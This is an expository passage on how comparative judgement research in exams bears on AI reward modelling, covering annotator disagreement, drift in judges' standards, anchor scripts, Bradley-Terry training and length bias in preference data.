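A reward model can predict a spread for each answer instead of weighting the judges. Gaussian reward models follow Thurstone's original idea and give each answer an average reward and a standard deviation. They predict the winner with Thurstone's formula, assuming the two answers' rewards are uncorrelated. A 60% win rate may then mean a small gap in average reward between answers that people judge consistently, or a large gap between answers that divide them. Comparisons alone don't fix the scale, because doubling every average and standard deviation leaves the win probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues also found that the averages and standard deviations such a model learned were strongly correlated, so the spread added little separate information.

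They solved this by adding two rough quality labels for each answer, which record whether it passes a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. An answer that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that passes the low one only 69% of the time, and the high one still 50%, has the same average but a standard deviation of 2, so opinions of it vary more.

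On MultiPref, the extra labels raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 71.7% with soft labels to between 78.4% and 82.1%. Gains on a benchmark of human preferences were smaller, and at least one version did worse than soft labels. Policies trained on these reward models also performed well. But the quality labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, and the simpler methods didn't use them, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from predicting the spread.

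A developer can make the policy cautious by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the average. In the experiments, this helped to pick better answers. It also favours answers that few people dislike over answers that some people love, so it is a choice about values as well as a guard against error.

A single standard deviation can't distinguish general uncertainty from a split between two camps of experts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains models to predict a probability for every point on a rating scale, so the predicted ratings for an answer can have one peak at 8 and another at 2. These models were 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. But those benchmarks test whether a model picks the preferred answer, not whether the peaks correspond to real groups of people.

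Comparisons do contain some information about the peaks if the pairs are varied enough. Suppose 60% of people rate answer A 8 and the rest rate it 2, while 60% rate answer B 6 and the rest rate it 4. Against an answer that everyone rates 5, A and B each win 60% of the time. Against an answer that everyone rates 7, A still wins 60% of the time, but B never wins.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

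If a developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, it can train a separate reward model for each group. Some researchers use demographic details or information about individual users for this. In the example with three answers, one reward model would rank A first and the other B, and a chatbot could give each user the answer that suits them.

Learning a separate reward for each group of experts needs more data, since each reward learns mainly from its own group's judgments. It also needs groups whose standards clearly differ. The Dutch essay judges fell into four types, but all four shared the same main concerns, so separate scores for each type might differ very little.

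Separate rewards must still be combined later if everyone has to receive the same result. A student's essay, for example, gets one grade whichever type of teacher reads it. Majority rule still chooses A, but if Borda points are used as the rewards, B has the higher average across the judges, with 1.4 points to A's 1.2. B also wins under a rule that protects the least satisfied group, which would get one point under B and none under A.

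A panel can instead judge each criterion separately, as Gray and colleagues propose. The school then has to decide openly how much argument and style should count, rather than leaving it to the mix of teachers on the panel.

### When the majority is wrong

According to *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022), advocates of comparative judgement mainly argue that people compare better than they rate and that the method distils the combined view of expert judges. The second argument assumes that a combined view is better than an individual one. It often is, as when the 17 GCSE markers together outperformed the principal examiner.

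Pooling works this way when judges make different mistakes and are each right more than half the time. It fails when most of them make the same mistake. Suppose two specialists and seven general doctors compare two medical answers, one of which reads well but contains a subtle error. Each specialist has a 95% chance of choosing the correct answer, while each general doctor has only a 40% chance because the error is easy to miss. The majority of the nine would be right 55% of the time, far less often than either specialist alone. With 19 general doctors instead of seven, the figure would fall to 32%.

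Most of the remedies above would make this problem worse or leave it undetected. A majority vote discards the specialists' choices. Infit flags the specialists as unusual judges, and their trust values, if learned from agreement with the panel, would fall, perhaps below zero. Soft labels at least record that some people dissented, but give the specialists no more weight than anyone else.

To find out whether a minority is right, a developer needs evidence beyond the votes. It can include some pairs in which one answer contains a verified error, then give more weight to the judges who catch it. It can also ask dissenting judges to explain their choices and let the rest of the panel reconsider. If the specialists point out the error, the general doctors may change their votes. Teachers who prefer argument to style probably won't persuade their colleagues as easily, since neither side has made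 a mistake.

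## When expert consensus shifts over time

The judges on a panel may agree with one another today and still disagree with the choices they made last year. Researchers call this drift, and it takes three forms. One judge may change during a session, perhaps by getting tired and skimming the last 20 essays. A whole panel may become harsher and fail an essay it would have passed last year. Or a profession may change what it values. English teachers, for example, might come to care less about argument and more about style.

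Comparisons within one session can't show whether a panel has become harsher, because a harsher panel is equally harsh on both items in a pair. The software also sets the average score to zero each session, so the average is the same whether the panel has become harsher or the students have written worse essays. This is a problem when someone uses the judgments to decide which essays pass or which AI answers are good enough to show to users, but not when a school only wants a ranking.

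### When a profession changes what it values

Suppose script A scores 2 for argument and 0 for style, while script B scores 0.5 and 2.5. A panel that weights argument at 0.7 and style at 0.3 puts A ahead by 1.4 to 1.1. If the profession later weights both at 0.5, B leads by 1.5 to 1.0. The label that a reward model would train on has reversed even though the scripts are the same.

A smaller shift would also have put B ahead, because the scripts tie when argument has a weight of 0.625 and B already leads at 0.6. If the scores are in logits, A wins 57% of comparisons under the old weights and 38% under equal weights. The order can flip only when each script is better on a different quality, since a script that is better on both argument and style wins under any weights.

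Official standards change too. The *International primary writing review* describes how England first planned to judge children's writing against a list of separate statements. The list proved burdensome and encouraged teachers to tick boxes, so officials switched to broader descriptions and asked which one fitted best. A vivid story that failed to show one skill might well have done better under the new approach.

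### How much markers drift

Most research on drift within a session concerns marking. Meadows and Billington reviewed this research in 2005 and found contradictory results. In one study, 16 examiners marked writing for a week and then re-marked scripts from the first day. Ten had become significantly harsher or more lenient. In another, judges' leniency stayed mostly the same for ten years, even though they were retrained before each session. Experience may explain part of the difference. When three groups judged school drama performances over a month, the novices' severity changed nearly four times as much as the experts'.

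Researchers at California State University put two essays into a large batch and had the same readers score them again a year later. On a six-point scale, the two scores matched only 20% of the time and were within one point of each other 58% of the time. Scores picked at random would match 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time. But two essays are a very small sample, and these may have been unusually hard to score.

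Exam staff in England suspected that accuracy falls towards the end of the two or three weeks of marking. Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues point out in *Marking consistency over time* that this impression may be misleading, because supervisors under pressure spend the last days checking the examiners who worry them most. According to Meadows and Billington, these researchers found only minor changes in severity in the marking of English exams in 2000.

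Feedback can itself cause drift, since an examiner told they are too lenient may overcorrect. Exam boards often correct for a harsh or lenient examiner by adding or subtracting a fixed number of marks. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) notes that this correction is untenable if the examiner becomes harsher or more lenient partway through marking.

In comparative judgement, changes in a judge's severity cancel out, but a judge may still get careless or start to notice different things partway through. An analyst can check for this by calculating each judge's infit separately for early and late decisions. A higher infit in the late decisions suggests that the judge has come to disagree more with the panel, but it doesn't show why.

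### Linking sessions with anchor scripts

No More Marking's *Using anchors to link judging sessions* describes the usual way to compare this year's essays with last year's. The school adds some of last year's scripts to the new session and fixes their scores at last year's values. The software then scores the new scripts relative to these anchors, so the average no longer has to be zero. If the new scripts average less than last year's, the panel has judged them to be worse. The company says links between sessions are very stable when about one script in five is an anchor.

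With anchors, it doesn't matter whether the panel has become harsher, because the new scripts get their scores from direct or indirect comparison with the old ones. Anchors don't show whether the panel's harshness has increased.

A change in what experts value is a bigger problem. Suppose the school uses script A as its only anchor, fixed at its old score of 1.4, and a new essay scores 0.8 for both argument and style. The old panel would have put the new essay 0.6 behind A. The new panel, which weights the two qualities equally, puts it only 0.2 behind. Because the software holds A at 1.4, it gives the new essay 1.2 instead of 0.8. Student work seems to have improved, but the score rose only because the new panel rates A lower than the old one did.

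With B as the only anchor, the same essay would get 0.4. With both anchors it gets about 0.8 because the two errors cancel, and the school can tell from the reversed order of A and B that something has changed. Anchors should therefore vary in their strengths as well as in their overall quality.

Test makers face the same problem with reused questions. England's National Reference Test, which tracks 16-year-olds' attainment in English and mathematics, keeps most of its questions from year to year. Its analysts check whether any question has leaked or become easier or harder relative to the others, and can leave it out when they link results across years. A school could drop an anchor script for the same reason. But if A has fallen and B has risen, the school can't tell from the scores which one to drop.

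### Comparing scripts from different years

Exam boards can also link years by asking judges to compare this year's scripts with last year's. The students have answered different questions, so judges have to allow for one paper being harder. *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) reports on 13 trials at the exam board OCR. OCR also used the method to help set real grade boundaries for seven papers in autumn 2020, when the pandemic had removed the usual statistical evidence.

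In a simplified version designed to save judges' time, most scripts appear in only one pair. The analyst uses the scripts' original marks to estimate which mark this year is equivalent to a given mark last year. If scripts with 60 marks this year win half their comparisons with scripts that got 62 last year, a grade boundary of 62 should fall to 60. These studies took an average of 32.5 hours of judges' time.

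The suggested boundaries ranged from 8% of the available marks below the real ones to 8% above, with an average difference of −1%. Six of the 36 differed significantly. The margin of error for a single boundary was about 5% of the marks, or 4 marks on an 80-mark paper, yet none of the real boundaries had moved by more than 3 marks between the two years. The method could catch a large change in difficulty but would often miss an ordinary one. Benton and colleagues also warn that agreement with the real boundaries doesn't prove that either set is correct, because boards set the real ones largely to keep the share of students at each grade stable.

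If examiners gave last year's sample two marks too many before the judging started, the new boundary will be wrong by about two marks. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* examines this risk. The judges may also misjudge how difficult the papers are. QCA (2007), the body that then oversaw England's exams, observed that nobody knew how accurate such judgments were, even after decades of use.

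The exam regulator Ofqual tested how accurately examiners can judge the relative difficulty of tests in *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025). It used booklets from the National Reference Test, whose relative difficulty was known from thousands of students' results. In 17 exercises, examiners compared scripts from pairs of booklets to estimate the difference in difficulty. On average, their estimates were within 1 mark out of 25 in English and 2 out of 50 in mathematics.

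The English booklets were equally difficult, so judges had nothing to adjust for. Some of the mathematics booklets differed in difficulty by more than 1.5 marks, and for these the judges usually adjusted too little. When the second booklet was easier, their comparisons implied that it was harder. They seem to have given students credit for doing well on easy questions. An exam board that relied on these judgments would have set the grade boundary too low and given some students a better grade than they had earned.

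### Fifty years of A-level mathematics

In *Fifty years of A-level mathematics*, Jones, Wheadon and colleagues examined whether the exam, which English students take at 18, has become easier. They collected 66 scripts from 1964, 1968, 1996 and 2012, all graded A, B or E. They retyped the questions, and one researcher copied out all the answers so that nobody could guess how old the scripts were. They then split the scripts into 546 answers to single questions.

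Twenty doctoral students in mathematics, from several countries, each compared 250 pairs of scripts and chose the better mathematician in each pair. None of them guessed the purpose of the study. The scale separation reliability (SSR) of their judgments was 0.80. A student with a B in 1996 or 2012 performed about as well as one with an E in the 1960s. Jones and colleagues found no decline between 1996 and 2012. The 2012 scripts scored slightly higher, but that comparison used only 24 scripts and could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

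The researchers worried that judges might have favoured students who faced easier questions. They wrote perfect answers to the questions from every year and asked 18 of the judges to compare them. The 1960s answers won again, so the judges weren't simply rewarding easy questions. Since the answers were perfect in every year, the result also suggests that part of the gap comes from the questions themselves.

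An earlier study used a separate ability test to estimate that A-level mathematics grades had lost more than three grades in value between 1988 and 2006. Jones and colleagues found a similar fall, but over a much longer period and before 1996. They think the earlier estimate may be too high because a general test is only a rough proxy for A-level mathematics performance. However, standards may also have risen and fallen in the decades for which they had no scripts.

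Every judge in the study was a mathematician of the 2010s. Jones and colleagues accept that the results reflect what such mathematicians valued at the time, and that examiners in 1964 might have preferred different work. In an older study, examiners who had to mark scripts from 1963 using the criteria of 1973 ignored some of what the earlier students had achieved because it was no longer on the syllabus.

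Jones and colleagues had one panel judge scripts written at different times, which is the right way to test whether students have changed. To test whether experts have changed, a researcher has to show the same scripts to panels at different dates.

### Changing preferences in AI data

Over a few days, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, and six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They changed most when each patient had several points in their favour.

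The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12), but people differed widely. A neural network based on Bradley-Terry had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people with the least stable answers and models than for the 147 with the most stable. In three of the four tests, its errors on the less stable group also increased with time since training. The participants were laypeople making unfamiliar choices over two weeks at most, so these figures are a poor guide to how much experienced teachers' or doctors' judgments would change in a year.

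People who evaluate AI answers also change their criteria as they work, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. The study observed nine software practitioners as they graded the output of a program that picked out names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two first insisted that everything the program picked out should be a proper noun, but after seeing how often it failed, they decided it was enough for most of them to be.

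Adding a criterion for an unforeseen mistake looks like learning, but relaxing one because the program keeps failing it looks more like leniency. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts and lay users also revised their criteria after seeing AI outputs, often by adding points about formatting and readability. This raises the question of how far such changes are genuine rather than reactions to the particular outputs people happened to see. Letting judges practise first may partly address this. One of the nine practitioners thought everyone should have to review 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

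People sometimes change their minds only after they have given their judgments. Someone may like a study plan when they read it and regret it after a month of following it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that developers miss these changes because they collect quick judgments at the time of the conversation, and proposes asking people again later.

### What a reward model learns from old labels

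A reward model trained on old judgments reflects the old standards until someone retrains it, and adding a few new labels may not help much. Suppose a dataset contains 900 old comparisons of A with B and 100 recent ones. A wins 57% of the old comparisons and 38% of the recent ones, or 55% overall, so the model still scores A higher. It would score B higher only if recent labels made up more than about 37% of the data.

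*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) found in experiments with direct preference optimisation that standard training treats new preferences as noise and learns the old ones, because most of the data are old. The paper's method gives older labels less weight. It did much better than standard training when preferences had changed sharply, and about as well when they had changed little or not at all.

The benefit depends on how fast the weights fall. Suppose a label in the example loses half its weight every year. If the old labels are two years old, they count for 225 against 100 for the new ones, and A stays ahead. After three years they count for about 113, and B takes the lead. But the weighted data are then only about as precise as 400 equally weighted labels, although the developer paid for 1,000. Discounting by age also reduces the weight of old judgments that are still correct, including all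 those on pairs where one answer is better in every respect.

Another idea is to show the reward model a few recent judgments so that it can infer the new standards without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that this can't work for unfamiliar preferences if the examples record only which answer won, however much data the developer has.

### A drift check with repeated pairs

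*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks and regular audits to catch drift among annotators. Research on exams suggests how to design such an audit. A developer sets aside anchor pairs, records how a panel judges them, and mixes them into later sessions without telling the judges.

Judges whose values have changed will often still choose the better answer in an easy pair, so most anchor pairs should make judges weigh one quality against another, as A and B do. Some pairs should be repeated within a session to measure how often judges change their minds when nothing else has changed. A few judges should also rate single answers, because comparisons can't show whether the panel has become harsher overall.

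| What changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ratings fall, but choices between pairs stay the same | The panel has become harsher |
| Judges contradict themselves more often late in a session, in no particular direction | Tiredness or carelessness |
| Choices move the same way on most pairs that trade argument against style | The judges value different things |
| New judges choose differently, but returning judges don't | The panel has changed, not its members' views |

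The developer should compare each answer's share of the vote at the two dates, which is much more useful than the share of judges who change their answer. If every judge is unsure between A and B, 49% will contradict themselves on a second viewing even when nothing has changed. After the switch to equal weights, 52% will do so. That increase is hard to notice, even though A's share of the vote has fallen from 57% to 38%.

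One pair isn't enough to detect even that fall. With 50 votes on the pair at each date, the fall would be only about twice its standard error. With ten votes on each of 20 similar pairs, or 200 votes per date, it would be about four times its standard error. These figures hold only if the votes are independent, so it is better to spread them over many judges than to ask the same ten people about every pair.

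### When to follow the change

Once a check finds drift, someone has to decide whether the old judgments or the new ones are right. Keswani and colleagues found that many of their participants relied more and more on the one or two facts they considered most important. The participants may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or have worked out what they really cared about. A developer would want to ignore the first change and follow the second, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

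Simple tests can help a developer work out why judges' decisions have changed. A change caused by tiredness should disappear after a rest, but one that comes from learning should last. The developer can also show judges their old and new decisions on the same pair and ask which they stand by and why. If doctors now reject an answer because a new trial has shown the treatment to be harmful, the old label is wrong and the developer should replace it. If they reject it only because they have grown used to an AI system's habits, the old label is probably better.

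Asking judges to be consistent can hide changes in their views. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to match earlier grades. A drift check would not have flagged those grades, but a model trained on them would have learned a view the judge no longer held.

Even when the new judgment is better, an exam board may have good reason to keep the old one for a while. Students from different years compete for the same jobs and university places, and teachers need to know what examiners will reward. A board should therefore announce any change in its standards and apply the new ones from a fixed date. An AI developer has less reason to wait, since users want answers that are good by today's standards. The developer can ask the current panel to judge the affected pairs again and keep the old labels on the rest.

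## How a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

A CJ session gives every script its own score. A reward model instead uses a function, r(x, y), that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, so it can also score answers that nobody has judged.

### The loss and one training step

Training adjusts the function's parameters to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

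−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model, so the expression inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigned to the choice people made. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* derives the loss from the same likelihood that CJ software maximises. CJ software adjusts the scores directly, while reward-model training adjusts the parameters that produce them.

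The loss is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores two logits higher, and 2.13 if it scores two logits lower.

A hypothetical reward model with two parameters shows how training works. It scores an answer by adding 0.5 times the quality of its argument to 0.5 times its length. A person prefers an answer with quality 3 and length 1 to one with quality 1 and length 4. The model scores the rejected answer higher, 2.5 to 2.0, so it gives the person's choice a probability of only 38%.

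The shortfall is 1 − 0.38, or 0.62. Each weight changes by the step size (0.1 here) times the shortfall times the difference between the two answers on that feature. The weight on argument changes by 0.1 × 0.62 × (3 − 1), or 0.12. The weight on length changes by 0.1 × 0.62 × (1 − 4), or −0.19.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on argument | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Weight on length | 0.50 | 0.31 |
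| Score of the preferred answer | 2.00 | 2.19 |
| Score of the rejected answer | 2.50 | 1.88 |
| Probability given to the person's choice | 38% | 58% |
| Loss | 0.97 | 0.55 |

If another person made the same choice, the shortfall would be only 0.42 and the weights would move less. A choice to which the model gave a 98% probability would hardly move them. The choices that move the weights most are therefore the ones the model rated unlikely, and some of those choices are slips.

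The step also changes the scores of answers that nobody compared. An answer to a different prompt, with an argument of 2 and a length of 2, drops from 2.00 to 1.88.

In a real reward model, the language model supplies thousands of features instead of two, and training adjusts both the features and their weights. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the data only once, because further passes tend to make the model fit the quirks of the training pairs.

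InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives six to 36 highly correlated pairs. The reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled these pairs into the dataset as separate examples. OpenAI instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their loss, so a prompt with nine answers counted no more than a prompt with four.

### Why each prompt can have its own zero point

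If people compare only answers to the same prompt, their choices don't set a common zero point for scores across prompts. If a reward model added 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt, the gaps between those answers would stay the same, and so would the loss. A tax answer that scores 6 may therefore be a worse response to its prompt than a poem that scores 2 is to its own.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt usually does no harm in training a policy, which only has to choose between possible answers to that prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by sampling four answers to each prompt and comparing each answer's reward with the average of the other three. The constant cancels out of that comparison.

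The lack of a fixed scale matters to a developer who wants to keep only the answers above a set standard. Scores from Wang and colleagues' best reward model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, and they warn that a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. To filter by a threshold, they recommend a model trained on ratings, whose scores run from 0 (unhelpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Schools have the same problem when they compare results from two comparative judgement (CJ) sessions without anchor scripts.

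### Learning from answers judged only once

Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots. By 2024 it had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 AI models, with each model appearing in about 26,000 on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in just one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as answers.

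The ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates a separate score for each answer, which doesn't work when each answer appears in only one comparison. Every answer has then either won or lost its only comparison, so its estimated score is infinite, and no chain of comparisons connects one pair to another. Even when randomly chosen pairs do connect the answers, the number of comparisons needed grows faster than the number of answers.

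Sports analysts have a similar problem with a team that has hardly played. They can estimate its strength from features it shares with other teams, such as its budget or players. In 1973, Springall applied this idea to the Bradley-Terry model by making each score a weighted sum of features, as in the two-parameter example above. A reward model also computes scores from features, but it uses a neural network. Thousands of comparisons between texts with similar features therefore help it score an answer that appears only once.

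Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained on the Bradley-Terry loss converges on the true reward, apart from an added constant, given enough comparisons and a true reward that changes smoothly with the features. But the guaranteed rate of improvement slows sharply as the number of features grows, and language models use thousands, so developers can't use the proof to work out how many comparisons to buy.

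### Which errors cancel and which the model learns

Suppose a dataset has 400 pairs in which one answer is better argued than the other, and a different person judges each pair. If people choose the better-argued answer 75% of the time, a quarter of the labels favor the worse-argued one. But the standard error of that 75% is only about two percentage points, so even without identifying those labels, the model can learn quite accurately that being better argued adds about 1.1 logits to an answer's score.

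This works for qualities that appear in many pairs. If only ten pairs in the dataset involved a dangerous drug interaction, the standard error would be 14 points, and a few careless judgments could train the model to reward the wrong responses. It is worth paying specialists to judge such pairs repeatedly.

Errors also have to be unrelated to anything the model can detect in the text. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. The model will learn to score the longer answer 0.41 logits higher, and more labels from similar people will only make its estimate of that gap more precise. Each person's preference for length may be too slight to notice, but the model applies it to every answer.

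A reward model can learn a bias that no judge has. If the better-argued answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length, because length predicts the winner and is much easier to detect than good argument. The way a developer assigns prompts to judges can also create a false pattern. If one teacher judges all the history prompts, the model may learn that teacher's taste as a general standard for history answers. Dividing each subject's prompts among several judges prevents this at no extra cost.

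Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) show in *LitBench* how much a shared pattern can matter. They paired stories posted on a Reddit forum in response to writing prompts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the winner. They kept only pairs in which the newer story won, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. The winner was longer in 65% of these pairs. They then removed pairs from the dataset until winners were as likely to be shorter as longer.

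To test these precautions, they trained small reward models on less carefully filtered data. A model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to the stories' ages levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs chosen to account for age but not length, levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. The same kind of model trained on 43,827 balanced pairs did better than either.

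The test pairs were balanced for length too, so a model that relied on length was bound to do badly. Some readers may like longer stories for good reasons, such as a fuller plot, and balancing can't separate those reasons from a lazy preference for length. Still, 20 times as much data didn't make up for the length pattern in it.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict accurate probabilities. If a developer generates 500 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters, so doubling or shrinking the gaps between them wouldn't change which answer is kept.

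A simpler method than Bradley-Terry ignores the pairing and treats each answer as a separate example. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether the answer won or lost, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier did better when more were.

Human error rates are probably in the range where the classifier does better. If InstructGPT's contractors made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, their 73% agreement would mean each was wrong about 16% of the time. However, the labels in these experiments came from existing reward models with artificial noise added, so they didn't reflect the habits that real judges share.

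The experiments also tested the rewards only by choosing the best of many finished answers. Training a policy is different because the size of the gaps between scores matters. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, while another scores them 1, 2 and 30. Both give the third answer the highest score, but they train a policy differently. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that penalty has a strength of 1 and the second and third answers were equally likely at the start, the first reward model makes the third answer 2.7 times as likely as the second. The other reward model makes it almost certain, which is a serious problem if the score of 30 was a mistake.

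A developer who only wants to pick the best of several drafts can therefore worry less about calibration than one who plans to train a policy.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Because a reward model pools evidence through features, the two answers in a pair don't mathematically have to respond to the same prompt. A judge could compare an explanation of photosynthesis with a travel plan and choose the one that better answers its own prompt.

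Sun and colleagues give a statistical reason for comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers from the same AI model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so judges find them hard to separate. Answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality. Sun and colleagues calculate that a simulated judge labels about 67% of pairs correctly when the answers vary little in quality, and 84% when the variance is ten times as large.

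Reward models trained on 40,000 pairs from different prompts outperformed models trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers. Randomly chosen answers differed about as little as the deliberately similar ones, so ordinary datasets might benefit from pairing answers across prompts. But very uneven pairs also have a drawback, because when one answer is almost certain to win, a tiny error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the score.

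The bigger doubt is whether people can make these comparisons. The simulated judges already had a number for every answer, but a person has to decide whether a good poem is better than a fair piece of tax advice. Exam research gives some reason for caution, since the examiners in Ofqual's study usually didn't adjust enough for mathematics questions being easy.

If people similarly favoured answers to easy prompts, the bias might not hurt the policy much, because an advantage shared by every answer to a prompt only shifts that prompt's zero point. But the bias would spoil the main extra benefit of cross-prompt pairs, which is that they could give all prompts a common zero.

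### Fitting a CJ scale first

A developer can also use comparisons in two stages, first fitting an ordinary comparative judgment (CJ) scale to a set of texts and then training a model to predict the scores. De Vrindt, Tack and colleagues (2024) tested this on school essays in *Predicting Initial Essay Quality Scores to Increase the Efficiency of Comparative Judgment*. The task closely resembles reward modelling, because the model had to score essays on a new topic after training on scores from teachers' judgments of essays on other topics.

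De Vrindt and colleagues used 306 argumentative essays by Dutch-speaking students aged about 16, from the same study in which judges explained their choices. The students wrote about having children, organ donation or stress. Panels of 42 to 55 judges compared random pairs of essays on each topic, and the researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry scale for each topic. They then trained language models on two topics and tested them on the third.

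Of the three Dutch language models tested, RobBERT performed best, and it did slightly better when given the assignment as well as the essay. The table compares RobBERT's predictions with the panel's final scores.

| Topic held out for testing | Essays | Judgments per essay | Squared correlation with the panel's scores | Fewer judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having children | 135 | 18 | 0.57 | 35% |
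| Organ donation | 136 | 13 | 0.59 | 15% |
| Stress | 35 | 27 | 0.63 | 41% |

The choice of language model mattered a great deal. The weakest of the three scored only 0.17 on the essays about having children. Differences between topics are less certain. There were only 35 essays on stress, so the true figure for that topic could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

None of the predictions reached the usual reliability standard of 0.70, so De Vrindt and colleagues used them as starting estimates for the judges' decisions to update, rather than proposing to replace the panel. They then replayed the recorded decisions in 20 random orders and counted how many were needed to reach that standard. For essays on having children and on stress, the number fell from more than nine per essay to fewer than six. For essays on organ donation, it fell from at least ten to fewer than nine. The average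 reduction was about 30%.

The benefit faded after about ten judgments per essay. On two topics, the method then did slightly worse than starting from nothing, though De Vrindt and colleagues suspect this was because they calculated the final scores without the predictions.

The savings were measured by replaying past decisions, not in a live session. The final scores also include the decisions used in the replay, so the test isn't fully independent. All three assignments asked for the same kind of writing, and a model trained on arguments might do much worse on stories or reports. The method is also unfair to a student whose unusual essay gets a low prediction, because the essay starts at a disadvantage and the panel has only six judgments, instead of nine, to correct it.

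### Scores first or pairs first

The two routes use decisions differently. With 1,000 decisions, a school could score 100 essays by comparing each one 20 times, or a developer could compare 2,000 texts once each. The model would learn from a few fairly accurate examples in the first case and many noisy ones in the second. De Vrindt and colleagues didn't train a model directly on the pairs, so their results can't show which route would have predicted the panel better.

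Fitting a scale first lets the school check the reliability of the scores, look into erratic judges and find disputed essays before any training starts. But training then normally treats every score as exact, even though some are much less certain than others. If adaptive pairing has exaggerated the gaps between scores, the model learns those exaggerated gaps.

Scores from different sessions can also be combined only if they mean the same thing in each. De Vrindt and colleagues thought it was safe to combine their three sessions because the assignments were so similar, but recommended putting the scores on a common scale first if the types of writing differ. Training directly on pairs avoids this problem, because each decision compares two texts from the same session. Pairs also suit AI developers because they usually have only a few answers to each prompt, and a full CJ session for every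 prompt would be far too expensive.

LitBench applies direct training to human writing on a larger scale. Its 43,827 training pairs contain 50,309 stories, so each story appears less than twice on average. The best Bradley-Terry model chose the more popular story in 78% of 2,480 test pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose AI given only instructions, a model from early 2025.

The results were much weaker on AI-written stories. Fein and colleagues had two OpenAI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed online workers the stories their reward model scored highest and lowest. The workers preferred the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin for a choice between the top and bottom of 64 stories, though Fein and colleagues see it as evidence that the model generalises. On five other writing benchmarks, most of them containing AI text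 or edited drafts, the reward model's accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%.

Online workers and Reddit voters may like different stories, which could explain part of the drop, and neither group is made up of experts. The AI stories may also have been very similar in quality. But a policy produces AI text, so a developer who trains a reward model on student essays or published fiction should test it on the policy's output before relying on it.

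### Combining ratings with comparisons

Wang and colleagues compared reward models trained on ratings with ones trained on comparisons of the same answers. Three to five annotators saw each pair of answers and rated both from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities. They then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

Agreement among the raw preferences was only moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments of each pair, then dropped pairs that still had wide disagreement or no clear winner, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement among the remaining judgments was 0.878, but that rise was partly guaranteed because the filtering had removed disagreeing judgments.

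They trained all the models from the same language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with known preferred answers.

| Training method | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted method multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a "much better" judgment counts three times as much as the weakest preference. Its score was so close to the ratings model's that the difference could easily be due to chance. Training on both ratings and comparisons gave the best result, and a further technique for adjusting the model's parameters raised the score to 94.1.

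Comparisons captured differences that the ratings missed. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues also turned ratings into artificial comparisons, but these trained a worse Bradley-Terry model. In the GCSE study, by contrast, artificial comparisons did about as well as real ones, but those examiners marked out of 40, which would have produced far fewer ties than a five-point scale.

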